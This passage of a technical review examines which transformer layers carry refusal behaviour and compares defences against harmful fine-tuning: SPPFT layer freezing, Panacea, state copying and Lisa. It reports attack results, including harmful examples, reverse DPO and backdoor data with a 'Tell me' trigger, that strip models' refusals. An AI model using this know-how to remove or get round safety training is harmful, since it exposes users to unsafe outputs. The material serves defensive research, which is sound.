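A high score means the example resembles the harmful answers more than the refusals. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1 complied with 3.5% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. After training on 1,000 random examples from Alpaca, it complied with 18.5%. It complied with 39% after training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, and with 0% after training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring.

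Removing the highest-scoring examples from a larger dataset helped less. The paper reports that when the top 2,000 of 10,000 coding examples were dropped before training Llama-3.1, 10.25% of test requests received the most harmful kind of answer, compared with 14.5% for random selection. On maths data, the share was 14.5% either way.

This filter provides a second test of the layer. When it used vectors from each layer of Llama-3 from 11 to 31, those from layer 13 selected the most damaging examples. That supports the choice of layer 13 without relying on alarming verbs. But it doesn't show that the layer detects harmful requests, because the filter may partly be measuring length. For Llama-3, the highest-scoring Alpaca answers averaged 354 tokens and the lowest-scoring 47, and refusals are usually short.

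### Searching for a weight change that undoes harmful training

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Panacea*, look for a small change $\varepsilon$ to the weights that makes harmful answers less likely when added after fine-tuning. They search for it during training, while the model learns the user's task:

$$\max_{w}\ \max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho}\ \lambda\big(h(w+\varepsilon)-h(w)\big)-g(w)$$

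Here $w$ stands for the weights, $g$ is the loss on the user's data, and $h$ is the loss on a set of harmful examples. A higher $h$ means that the model finds harmful answers less probable. The constant $\rho$ limits the size of the change, and $\lambda$ sets how much its effect counts relative to the user's task. For a small change, the best choice follows the gradient of $h$:

$$\varepsilon^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}$$

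Each layer's part of this change is therefore proportional to its part of the gradient. If the gradient is three times as long in layer 8 as in layer 20, the weights of layer 8 move three times as far. This gives every layer a score instead of selecting a band of layers. Wang and colleagues report that layers differ in what they call "safety affinity", and take this as further evidence that safety varies by layer.

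A high score shows that a layer strongly affects how probable harmful text is, but not that the layer plays a role in refusal. Wang and colleagues also added random noise to a fine-tuned model's weights. This made its answers less harmful, but the strongest noise cut accuracy on the user's task to 0.7%, so the model was harmless at that level mainly because it could do very little.

Panacea can't settle the disagreement over Llama-2-7b-chat either, because its default model is the base version of Llama-2-7B, on which Wang and colleagues did their own alignment training with 5,000 examples. Even if its scores pointed to the same layers as another method, the different alignment training would make the comparison uncertain.

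### Copying the original model's state into the damaged one

Lee and colleagues start from a model that has already lost its refusal and ask how much of the original model's processing would bring it back. They keep a copy from before the harmful fine-tuning and run the two side by side:

1. Give both models the same harmful prompt.
2. At one chosen layer, replace the damaged model's vectors at every position with those of the original model.
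3. Let the damaged model's remaining layers process these vectors and choose the next token.
4. Add that token to both models' text, replace the vector at the new position in the same layer, and continue until the reply is complete.
5. Count coherent refusals over 40 or 100 prompts, then repeat the test at another layer.

After the replacement, the layers above receive the input that the original model would have given them. If copying at layer 15 restores refusal, the damaged layers 16 to 31 can still produce a refusal when given that input. But the copied state depends on all the layers from 0 to 15, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of layer 15.

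When copying is done at the last layer, the original model does nearly all the computation, which gives the highest refusal rate that the method can restore. The transition depth is the shallowest tested layer that reaches at least half of this rate. In one set of runs on Llama-3.1-8B, the model refused 0% to 5% of harmful prompts with copying at layer 12, 77% to 91% at layer 15, and 90% to 93% at layer 18. Because the rise is so sharp, thresholds of a quarter and three quarters also gave layer 15.

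Lee and colleagues copied states from other prompts to check whether any foreign state would make the model refuse. States from harmless prompts never produced more than 10% refusals. At layer 18, states from a different harmful prompt produced 47% to 55%, compared with 90% to 95% for states from the matching prompt. By layer 27, the mismatched harmful states worked about as well as the matching ones. The copied state is therefore still partly specific to the request in the middle of the network, while near the end it leads to a refusal of almost any harmful request.

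### Transition depths in six models

The next table gives the transition depth as the layer number divided by the number of layers. The dose is the number of harmful training examples. The smallest successful dose is the lowest one at which fine-tuning removed refusal in at least one run.

| Model | Layers | Smallest successful dose | Depth at that dose | Depth at dose 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
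| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 32 | 25 | 41% | 47% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 25 | 34% | 50% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 5 (one run) | 38% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 5 | 38% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 10 (two runs) | 38% | 65% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 5 | 68% | 81% |

The depth was greater at dose 100 than at the smallest successful dose in all six models. This is probably because a few examples barely change the upper layers, so a sound input is enough to make them refuse again, while more examples change these layers further, so more layers have to come from the original model. But the average depth was the same at doses 50 and 100, even though the bulk of the weight changes moved deeper in the four models that Lee and colleagues examined. The size of the weight changes alone therefore doesn't explain the depth.

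The evidence for a shift with dose is suggestive but not firm. The six models come from only four families, and all four would point the same way by chance one time in 16. Runs at the same dose also vary. The three Llama runs at dose 100 averaged layer 17, and given the layers tested and the reported spread, the individual results must have been 15, 15 and 21. When Lee and colleagues trained three more copies at that dose, all three gave layer 15.

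### Three questions behind the different answers

Five models have results from more than one method. The shares below again divide layer numbers by the number of layers.

| Model | Method | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Scaling bands | [6,14] | 19% to 44% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Deleting layers | 4, 5, 6 | 13% to 19% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Scaling bands | [6,12] | 19% to 38% |
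| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Scaling single layers | 13 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Scaling single layers | 13 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Copying states, dose 100 | 17 | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | Deleting layers | 2 to 6 | 6% to 19% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Scaling single layers | 16 | 50% |
| Phi-3-mini | Scaling bands | [11,15] | 34% to 47% |
| Phi-3-mini | Scaling single layers | 21 | 66% |

The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Linear probes and the angular gap show where harmful prompts become distinguishable from harmless ones. Deleting layers shows which ones refusal depends on, and scaling them shows which ones can strengthen or weaken it. Copying states shows how far up the network one has to copy to reverse the damage from fine-tuning. Panacea's scores are closest to this last measure, but they concern changes to weights rather than to internal states.

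The first and last of these can have different answers in one model, as they do in Llama-3.1. Lee and colleagues trained probes on the original model and applied them unchanged to damaged copies. The probes still separated the two kinds of prompt at all four depths, with an AUROC between 0.892 and 0.997. But copying the original model's state into the damaged copies at layer 9, the shallowest of the four, restored refusal on at most 1% of prompts.

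In the damaged models, the probe's scores largely keep their order but not their level. Across all six models at dose 100, the AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995. But with their original cut-off between harmful and harmless, the probes were at most 60% accurate in 49 of 72 tests, because fine-tuning had shifted the scores of both groups. Any later layer that relied on a fixed level of this signal would fail in the same way, although nobody has shown that the models work like this.

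The layers that refusal depends on don't mark the transition depth either. Lee and colleagues studied a direction in the residual stream that refusal depends on. Removing it from every layer of four original models cut refusal rates from 92–99% to 2–6%, while removing a random direction had no effect. The last layer that contributed to this direction was above the transition depth in two models and below it in the other two. Removing the direction at the final layer alone also stopped the models from refusing, so by that test refusal depends on the final layer, which none of the methods in the table identified.

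### How much depends on the model

Transition depths allow a fairer comparison between models because the method stays the same. In OLMo-2, the one family with two sizes, model size made little difference to relative depth. The transition came at layer 16 in the 7B model (50% of its depth) and layer 21 in the 13B model (53%).

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B-DPO share a base model but had different alignment training. Their transition depths at dose 100 were 53% and 47%, a gap of two layers, which is smaller than the spread between the Llama runs. In the later runs, the transition was at layer 15 every time for both models. There is no sign in this pair that alignment training moves the transition, but one pair can't rule it out.

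The largest differences are between families. Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B both have 48 layers, but the depths identified were 65% and 81%. Families differ in original training data, design and alignment training, so the comparison doesn't show which of these is responsible. Results can also differ within a family. LARF picked layer 13 in both Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, but layer 25 in Qwen2 and layer 18 in Qwen2.5.

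Both searches used Llama-2-7b-chat, so the model's family, size or alignment training can't explain why one found layers [6,14] and the other found layers 4 to 6. Most of the difference probably arises because one search strengthened layers and the other deleted them, but the prompts, the way of judging replies and the number of layers kept also differed. Lee and colleagues didn't measure a transition depth for this model, so copying states can't yet show whether either range matches the place where damage can be reversed.

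### What carries over to a new model

Someone with a new model can reuse any of these procedures, but not the layer numbers. Llama-3.1's transition is 53% of the way through the model. Applying that percentage to Yi-1.5-9B would suggest layer 25, but the measured transition is around layer 39. Even the same model needs a new measurement if the expected training data changes. In Llama-3.1, the transition moved from layer 12 with five harmful examples to an average of layer 17 with a hundred.

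The methods also differ in what they require. Deleting and scaling layers need only the original model. LARF's search on a 32-layer model takes 9,240 replies (21 layers × 4 scalings × 110 prompts) of at most 32 tokens each. Copying states takes fewer replies, about 320 for eight layers and 40 prompts, but the defender must first damage a copy of the model by fine-tuning it on harmful data. One damaged copy isn't enough, because separate fine-tuning runs can give different depths.

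Protecting layers can fail even when their location has been measured carefully, because training can also change the unprotected layers. When Lee and colleagues froze every layer up to the transition depth, training on a hundred harmful examples still removed refusal in all six models.

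## Freezing the band when the training data is not openly harmful

Freezing is the simplest way to protect a band once a developer has located it. In Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), the method of Li and colleagues, the developer fine-tunes the model as usual but keeps the band's weights unchanged. The method works best when the training data contains no harmful requests or answers, and most of the published evidence for it comes from such data.

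### The procedure

1. Find the band by scaling layers and counting refusals. Each model needs this search only once.
2. Switch off the gradients for every weight in the band.
3. Train all the other layers on the user's data.
4. Give the new model harmful requests and unseen examples of the task, and compare the results with those from before fine-tuning.

In symbols, each training step changes the weights $\theta_l$ of layer $l$ as follows:

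$$\theta_l \leftarrow \theta_l-\eta\,m_l\,\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal{L},\qquad m_l=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a\le l\le b\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the user's data, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $[a,b]$ is the band. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the band is [6,12], so fine-tuning updates layers 0 to 5 and 13 to 31 and leaves the seven layers in the band unchanged.

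Setting the gradients to zero doesn't always freeze the band, because many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step (weight decay), and some do this even where the gradient is zero. Leaving the band's weights out of the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the weights, is safer.

Fine-tuning still updates layers 0 to 5, so the residual stream entering the frozen band changes slightly. SPPFT therefore works only if the band can still process the early layers' output correctly.

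Li and colleagues tested full fine-tuning but not LoRA. With LoRA, the equivalent of freezing the band would be to attach no adapters (the small added matrices $B$ and $A$) to its layers, which would then use $W$ alone instead of $W+BA$. In Llama-3, this would remove 22% of the trainable parameters if every layer normally gets adapters of the same size. The published results may not carry over to LoRA, because low-rank updates change the remaining layers differently from full fine-tuning.

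### What freezing saves in computation

Li and colleagues claim that SPPFT takes less computation than full fine-tuning but give no measurements. A rough estimate suggests the saving is small. If the forward pass through a layer takes one unit of work, the backward pass takes about two, one to calculate how the loss depends on the layer's input and one to calculate how it depends on the layer's weights. Freezing the layer removes only the calculation for the weights. The calculation for the input is still needed because layers 0 to 5 are being trained and their gradients pass back through the band. A frozen layer therefore takes about two units instead of three, and freezing 7 of 32 layers saves about 7% of the work. Across the four published bands, the saving ranges from 5% in Phi-3 to 11% in gemma.

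The saving in memory is larger. Adam, the most common kind of optimizer, stores two running averages for every weight it trains. Llama-3's seven frozen layers hold about 1.5 billion weights, so freezing them saves about 12 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Both savings are nearly zero with LoRA, because it doesn't train the large original matrices anyway.

### Results on normal, implicit and backdoor data

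Li and colleagues used normal, implicit and backdoor data to fine-tune the four models whose bands they had located. Each run made three passes over its dataset in batches of four examples. They trained every model with full fine-tuning, with SPPFT, and with selected neurons frozen instead of whole layers. They then measured each model's harmful rate on their 520 test requests.

Before fine-tuning, the four models had an average harmful rate of 2.79%. The table gives the average rise in percentage points.

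| Training data | Full fine-tuning | Neurons frozen | SPPFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 25.53 | 25.33 | 3.51 |
| Implicit | 58.03 | 56.25 | 2.84 |
| Backdoor | 57.74 | 56.30 | 4.23 |

(In their text, Li and colleagues give the backdoor rises as 57.93 and 4.42 points, but the results they print for the individual models average to the slightly lower figures here.)

The difference is large and consistent. The highest harmful rate after any of the twelve SPPFT runs was 9.62%, below the lowest rate after the twelve full fine-tuning runs, 10.58%. The average harmful score, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5, rose by at most 0.18 with SPPFT and by between 0.9 and about 2.2 with full fine-tuning.

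Normal data is closest to what an honest developer would use, and there the models differed a good deal:

| Model | Learning rate | Before | Full fine-tuning | SPPFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.0001 | 5.77% | 44.42% | 9.62% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.0003 | 1.35% | 10.58% | 2.88% |
| gemma-2b-it | 0.0001 | 3.27% | 18.27% | 5.58% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 0.0006 | 0.77% | 40.00% | 7.12% |

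SPPFT prevented between 83% and 90% of the rise in harmful rate in every model, so the models that full fine-tuning damaged most also lost the most refusal under SPPFT. This explains most of the spread in the last column. It is less clear why full fine-tuning damages some models so much more than others. The learning rate alone can't explain it, since Llama-2 was trained at three times Llama-3's rate and its harmful rate rose only a quarter as much.

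The protection is also incomplete. Phi-3 answered 4 of the 520 harmful requests before fine-tuning and 37 after SPPFT, though that is far fewer than the 208 it answered after full fine-tuning.

The learning rates here are 10 to 60 times the 0.00001 that Li and colleagues used in their separate experiments with harmful examples. Earlier experiments on Llama-2 found that higher rates generally damage refusal more. At a lower rate, a model would probably lose less of its refusal without any protection, so SPPFT would have less loss to prevent.

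The implicit set is four times as large as the normal set, so three passes over it take 3,000 training steps instead of 750. The averages therefore don't show that implicit data is inherently more destructive than normal data. Llama-3 ended with a slightly lower harmful rate after implicit data (42.69%) than after normal data (44.42%).

The backdoor result is the hardest to interpret because Li and colleagues don't state whether they added the trigger, "Tell me", to the 520 test requests. If they didn't, the result shows that SPPFT limits the general damage from this dataset, but a model could still answer a harmful request that began with "Tell me".

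Fine-tuning with SPPFT on backdoor data made from a second general dataset, alpaca-clean, raised the harmful rate by an average of 3.74 points, close to the result on the finance data. The paper gives no figure for full fine-tuning on the alpaca-clean data.

### Why freezing the middle can be enough

After SPPFT on the implicit data, Llama-3 answered only two more of the 520 harmful requests than before fine-tuning. This is a little surprising, because the training teaches the model to begin its answers with "Sure, the answer is", and the 19 layers above the frozen band could still learn to produce this opening for every request.

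Freezing the band may work here because all the training questions are harmless. The frozen band may continue to represent harmful and harmless questions differently. The upper layers would then learn to produce "Sure" from the harmless states without being trained on the harmful ones. If the band could change too, training might blur the distinction. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation, although they could have repeated their angular comparison on the fine-tuned models to see whether the gap remained. If the explanation is right, the protection should weaken when the training data includes harmful questions, because the upper layers can then learn to answer those too.

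### Freezing the wrong layers

SPPFT might work only because freezing any part of a model leaves less of it free to change. In that case, freezing other layers should also preserve some refusal. Li and colleagues tested this by freezing all the layers before the band, or all those after it. The table gives harmful rates on implicit data, with the number of frozen layers in brackets.

| Model | None frozen | Band | Before the band | After the band |
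|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 42.69% | 6.15% (7) | 65.77% (6) | 33.65% (19) |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 58.85% | 6.73% (9) | 70.96% (6) | 50.58% (17) |
| gemma-2b-it | 54.04% | 6.35% (6) | 57.88% (6) | 44.42% (6) |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 87.69% | 3.27% (5) | 65.58% (11) | 58.65% (16) |

Gemma is the only model whose controls froze as many layers as the band contains, so the number of frozen layers does not confound its comparison. In gemma, freezing the band was far more effective than freezing six layers on either side of it.

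The mismatch in the other models mostly strengthens the case for the band. Other things being equal, freezing more layers should protect more, since freezing the whole model would leave it unchanged. But in Llama-3, freezing 19 layers outside the band gave a harmful rate of 33.65%, while freezing seven layers in the band gave 6.15%. In Phi-3, freezing the band's five layers protected more than freezing 11 or 16 layers elsewhere. The comparison is weaker for the early layers of the two Llama models, where the control froze one layer fewer than SPPFT in Llama-3 and three fewer in Llama-2. Even so, freezing too few layers can't explain why those controls did worse than freezing none.

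When the early layers are frozen, only the other layers can change during training. The band may then change more than it would in full fine-tuning, which would weaken refusal. Lee and colleagues measured a similar effect in training on harmful examples, where freezing some layers increased the average update to each remaining weight matrix. Phi-3 doesn't fit this explanation, because freezing its early layers reduced the harmful rate by 22 points.

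On normal data, neither control kept the harmful rate nearly as low as SPPFT did in any model. Freezing the early layers of Llama-2 gave a harmful rate of 33.65%, compared with 10.58% for full fine-tuning. In gemma, both controls ended slightly above full fine-tuning, at 19.42% and 19.81%.

These controls also help compare methods that disagree about which layers are safety-critical. In Llama-2, the deletion search picked layers 4, 5 and 6, but freezing layers 0 to 5, which include two of those three, did not protect refusal at all. In Phi-3, scaling single layers pointed to layer 21, but the model still answered more than half of the harmful requests when layers 16 to 31 were frozen. For this kind of fine-tuning, it is better to freeze the bands that Li and colleagues found than those alternatives, though other layers may still contribute to refusal.

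The controls don't show how precisely the band has to be placed. Li and colleagues compared freezing the band with freezing all the layers below it or all the layers above it, but not with freezing a band of the same width two or three layers higher or lower. That would be a more demanding test. Some of the refusal counts in the original search were so close that a shifted band might protect refusal nearly as well. They also report that freezing part of the band protects less than freezing all of it, which suggests that the width matters, but they give no figures.

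### Freezing individual neurons instead

Wei and colleagues proposed in 2024 that safety depends on scattered "security-critical" neurons, but found that freezing them didn't stop fine-tuning from weakening refusal. Li and colleagues repeated the test, freezing the same proportion of the model as SPPFT does, and found that it made little difference. In Llama-3 on implicit data, the harmful rate was 41.92% with the neurons frozen and 42.69% without freezing, a difference of four requests. The largest benefit in the twelve runs was about six points, in Phi-3.

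Li and colleagues suspect that many of the chosen neurons have more to do with understanding text than with safety. The frozen neurons are also scattered through the network, which may itself be a problem. The neurons around them keep changing, so no layer as a whole works as it did before, whereas freezing a band preserves an unbroken stretch of the original model.

More recent work suggests that freezing scattered weights can help, though much of the damage remains. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on an ordinary task. They tested its safety with direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, then averaged the results into one score, where lower is safer. With nothing frozen, the score was 53.84. Freezing 10% of the weights, chosen for their relevance to safety, lowered it to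 33.95, while freezing 30% lowered it to 21.44 and freezing 50% to 18.43.

Kim and colleagues argue that the trouble lies in the way a model stores its weights. What matters for refusal may be a pattern across many entries of a weight matrix, so freezing some entries still lets training disturb the rest of the pattern. They therefore rewrite each matrix before choosing what to freeze. First they collect the vectors that enter the matrix while the model processes harmful requests and refusals, as the columns of a matrix $H$. They then find the main directions $U$ along which these vectors lie, and express the weights in those directions:

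$$HH^\top=U\Sigma U^\top,\qquad \widetilde{W}=WU$$

This is like turning a map so that a diagonal road runs straight up the page and one coordinate is enough to give a position along it. Freezing the 10% of entries in $\widetilde{W}$ that most affect the loss on refusals gave a score of 14.67, better than freezing half of the original weights. The study shows that when one choice of small components fails to protect refusal, another may still work, but it leaves open whether this method would beat a frozen band.

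In *ASCENT*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning with SPA, a method that protects individual safety-critical parameters, on newer models. They used LoRA on four harmless tasks and measured how often harmful requests from the JailbreakBench test set succeeded. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate rose from 24.0% to an average of 33.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and to 30.0% with SPA. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, it rose from 25.5% to 30.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and to 28.6% with SPA. SPA thus prevented roughly two-fifths of the increase in both models.

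### What the frozen model fails to learn

Li and colleagues used three measures to check whether freezing the band reduces performance, and found very little loss. Some loss would have been unsurprising, because a frozen band can't adapt to the user's task. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* raises this objection to freezing methods in general.

They first compared the models' answers to 500 unseen questions from the finance dataset with the dataset's own answers, using Rouge-L. This score depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come in between. If the sequence has $\ell$ words, the model's answer $n$ and the reference answer $m$, the usual form is

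$$P=\frac{\ell}{n},\qquad R=\frac{\ell}{m},\qquad \text{Rouge-L}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference is "interest grows on earlier interest" and the model writes "interest grows on earlier interest payments", they share a five-word sequence, so $P=5/6$, $R=1$ and the score is about 0.91. An answer with the same meaning but different wording could score close to zero.

SPPFT scored higher than full fine-tuning in ten of the twelve runs. The exceptions were Llama-2 on normal data, where SPPFT scored 0.248 and full fine-tuning 0.270, and Gemma on backdoor data, where SPPFT scored 0.315 and full fine-tuning 0.318. SPPFT fell furthest behind on Llama-2 with normal data, which was also the run in which full fine-tuning damaged refusal the least.

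The second measure was MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. SPPFT scored lower in three of the twelve runs, by at most 0.005, and higher in the other nine, including by 0.049 for Llama-2 on implicit data. The third measure was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges answers to general instructions. Li and colleagues report these scores for normal and backdoor data. SPPFT scored lower in five of the eight comparisons, by at most 0.3 points, higher in two and the same in one.

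Freezing the band may still limit how well a model learns a new task. MMLU and AlpacaEval mostly test abilities that the models had before fine-tuning. Rouge-L is the only measure of the new task, and Li and colleagues don't report the models' scores on it before fine-tuning. If Llama-3 already scored 0.27 on the finance questions, it learned little with either method, and the similar scores would be weak evidence of how well a frozen model learns.

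The higher Rouge-L scores on implicit data may reflect weaker learning. The training answers begin with "Sure, the answer is", but the reference answers probably don't, so a model that had fully learned this opening would score slightly lower on every test question than one that had learned it less well. Counting how often the SPPFT models used the phrase would show whether they had learned it.

A better test would use tasks on which fine-tuning makes an obvious difference. In the experiments of Qi, Wang and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic from 78.6% to 94.0%, and its Rouge-L score for summarising conversations from 28.0 to 45.0 on a scale of 100. With SPA, which protects individual parameters, the model reached 93.6% and 44.0, so the protection reduced the gains only slightly. Freezing a band could reduce them more, because it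 freezes everything the band's layers do, including whatever they contribute to the task.

### Independent evidence

Lee and colleagues ran the only known independent test of SPPFT. They trained models on harmful requests with harmful answers and found that the protection was much weaker. They point out that the original evaluation used other kinds of data, so their result doesn't contradict it. The results on normal, implicit and backdoor data still come only from Li and colleagues, who report a single figure for each model and dataset, with no repeated runs to show how much the figures vary by chance.

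Two later papers cite SPPFT but do not include it in their comparisons. Qi, Wang and colleagues compare their method with four other defences, and Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, compare theirs with six others. So there is still no known test of SPPFT on Llama-3.1 or Qwen3 with harmless training data.

Any such test would need an unprotected model for comparison, because harmless LoRA training often does little damage, and a model with a frozen band would then look safe even if the freezing had no effect. In the SLDR experiments, Llama-3.1 gave unsafe answers to only 1.6% of harmful requests after twenty passes over a clean set of film-review sentences. One of the defences tested there raised this to 3.4%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harmless LoRA training raised the refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from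 82% to 95%. Of the four small models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained, only the smallest, with about a billion parameters, became more harmful on average.

Other harmless training does cause damage that a frozen band might prevent, and the damage can keep growing long after the three passes that Li and colleagues used. When Zhang and colleagues extended their training on database code from 5 passes to 20, Llama-3.1's rate of harmful answers rose from 28.5% to 45.0% and Mistral-7B-v0.3's from 34.5% to 62.4%. The four defences they compared, none of which freezes layers, also weakened with longer training. With the best of them, which restricts changes to the first few tokens of an answer, Llama-3.1's rate still rose from 10.8% after 5 passes to 25.0% after 20. The weights in a frozen band can't change, but those in the layers around it can, and nobody has published a test of SPPFT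 over that many passes.

Li and colleagues recommend SPPFT to people who fine-tune open models on their own computers and to companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. A company would have to find the band in each model it offers and consider what happens when harmful examples get past its content filter. Its customers would submit data as before. Li and colleagues name no company that has adopted the method.

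## Freezing the band when the data contains harmful examples

Freezing the band may work so well on harmless data because training never pushes the upper layers to answer a harmful question. Harmful examples remove that advantage. When Li and colleagues mixed some into ordinary data, SPPFT still helped, but less as their number grew. In a harsher test that Lee and colleagues published in October 2026, models with frozen layers lost nearly all explicit refusals after training on a hundred harmful examples.

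### Harmful examples mixed with normal ones

Li and colleagues added 50, 100 or 200 harmful examples to 1,000 normal ones, which they describe as 5%, 10% and 20% harmful data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat and Phi-3 on each mixture and measured the harmful rate.

| Model | Harmful examples | Full fine-tuning | Lisa | SPPFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 50 | 26.0% | 20.7% | 7.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 100 | 53.7% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
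| Llama-2-7b-chat | 200 | 93.5% | 80.3% | 68.3% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 50 | 59.4% | 41.9% | 8.1% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 100 | 90.7% | 61.3% | 23.3% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 200 | 98.8% | 87.4% | 78.8% |

With 50 harmful examples, SPPFT prevented 73% of the rise in Llama-2's harmful rate and 87% of the rise in Phi-3's. With 200, it prevented only 27% and 20%. Phi-3's harmful rate under SPPFT more than tripled when the number of harmful examples doubled from 100 to 200.

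The table includes *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a rival defence that leaves every layer trainable. *Lisa* alternates between training on safety examples and training on the user's data. In each phase it adds a penalty of $\frac{\rho}{2}\|w-w_t\|^2$ to the loss, where $w$ is the current weights, $w_t$ is the weights at the last switch and $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty. This limits how far each phase moves the model from where the other left it.

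SPPFT did better than Lisa in all six comparisons, and it needs no safety examples during training. But Li and colleagues ran Lisa with its default settings, and tuning it for these models might have narrowed the gap. Huang and colleagues found that settings affected the results of a version of Lisa without the penalty. Its harmful score was 37.3% when 900 of every 1,000 steps went to safety examples, and 48.4% when only 100 did.

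*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same comparison as Lee and colleagues, providing another independent test of SPPFT. The experiment trained Llama-2-7B to classify sentences from film reviews, with harmful examples mixed into the data. At 5% harmful data, the harmful score was 72.7 without a defence, 61.1 with Lisa and 40.9 with SPPFT. At 50%, the three scores were 82.0, 72.2 and 64.9.

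SPPFT again beat Lisa, but its score of 40.9 at the lowest fraction is far worse than anything Li and colleagues found at 5%. Freezing also reduced accuracy on the film reviews, which was between 1.5 and 5.9 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning across the four mixtures. In the original evaluation, Rouge-L scores had hardly fallen.

### Training a model to prefer harmful answers

Li and colleagues also tried reverse DPO, in which the trainer marks the harmful answer in each pair as the better one.

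Reverse DPO raised the harmful rates of the four models to between 26.5% and 41.6% when all layers were trainable, and to between 10.8% and 16.4% when the band was frozen. Freezing prevented 86% of the rise in Llama-3 and 57% to 65% of it in the other three models.

These results suggest that the protection doesn't depend on one particular training method. It's unclear how much harmful data it can withstand, because Li and colleagues don't report how many pairs they used. They also didn't freeze other layers for comparison, here or in the tests on mixed data, so the benefit might not depend on freezing the band in particular.

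### What the defence assumes about the attacker

Li and colleagues assume that a provider's filter removes openly harmful examples, so their tests on mixed data show what happens when the filter fails.

They also assume that a malicious customer doesn't know which layers are frozen, but this secrecy probably matters less than it seems, because training on harmful data changes whichever layers aren't frozen, whether or not the customer knows which those are. Lee and colleagues describe an attacker who knows what the defender has frozen, but this attacker only trains the remaining layers, as a company using SPPFT would do anyway. An attacker who knew which layers were frozen could perhaps design data to exploit that, but neither group tested this.

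### Freezing every layer up to the transition depth

Lee and colleagues first located each model's transition depth by copying in the original model's state. They then froze every layer from 0 to about that depth and repeated the harmful fine-tuning. This froze far more of the network than SPPFT does: 16 of 32 layers in Tulu-3, 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 40 of 48 in Yi-1.5-9B.

They ran the test three times on each of their six models, each time with different randomly chosen training examples and test prompts. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the opposite end of the network (layers 14 to 31 in Llama-3.1).

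The original models refused 91% to 100% of harmful requests. After LoRA training on a hundred harmful examples and no other data, the models with the band frozen refused at most 3% in any of the 18 runs. With the matched freeze, they refused at most 7%, so neither freeze gave useful protection by this measure. Full fine-tuning gave the same result in Llama-3.1, the only model on which Lee and colleagues tried it with the band frozen.

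### The published bands under the same test

SPPFT freezes a narrower band than the freeze up to the transition depth and leaves the layers below that band trainable. Lee and colleagues therefore also tested the four bands that Li and colleagues had published, on the same four models and with full fine-tuning. The matched freeze covered a band of equal width higher in the network. The table gives the share of coherent refusals across three runs, again with a hundred harmful examples.

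| Model | Band | Before | Nothing frozen | Band frozen | Matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | [6,12] | 98–100% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | [6,14] | 99–100% | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| gemma-2b-it | [6,11] | 93–97% | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | [11,15] | 99–100% | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

Only gemma showed any sign of benefiting from freezing the band, and even there the matched freeze did better in one of the three runs. On implicit data, freezing gemma's band had protected refusal far better than freezing six layers on either side. Harmful data seems to weaken the protection and remove the advantage of choosing the right layers.

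Changing the layers below a frozen band can also remove refusal. When Lee and colleagues used LoRA to train only layers 0 to 3 and froze everything above, refusal fell to between 0% and 32% in all six of their models. Every band that Li and colleagues published leaves at least the first six layers trainable, so placing the band more precisely would not prevent this.

### How many harmful examples a frozen model can withstand

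Freezing works much better when the data contains only a few harmful examples. Lee and colleagues repeated the freeze up to the transition depth with fewer harmful examples. They used a different number for each model because some models need more than others before they lose refusal at all.

| Model | Dose | Nothing frozen | Frozen to transition depth | Matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
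| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

In Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2-7B, freezing the band kept refusal close to its original level, and the matched freeze did far worse. These two results are the best evidence that the choice of layers matters when the data is harmful. Tulu-3 and Qwen2.5 kept part of their refusal, although in Qwen2.5 the matched freeze did almost as well.

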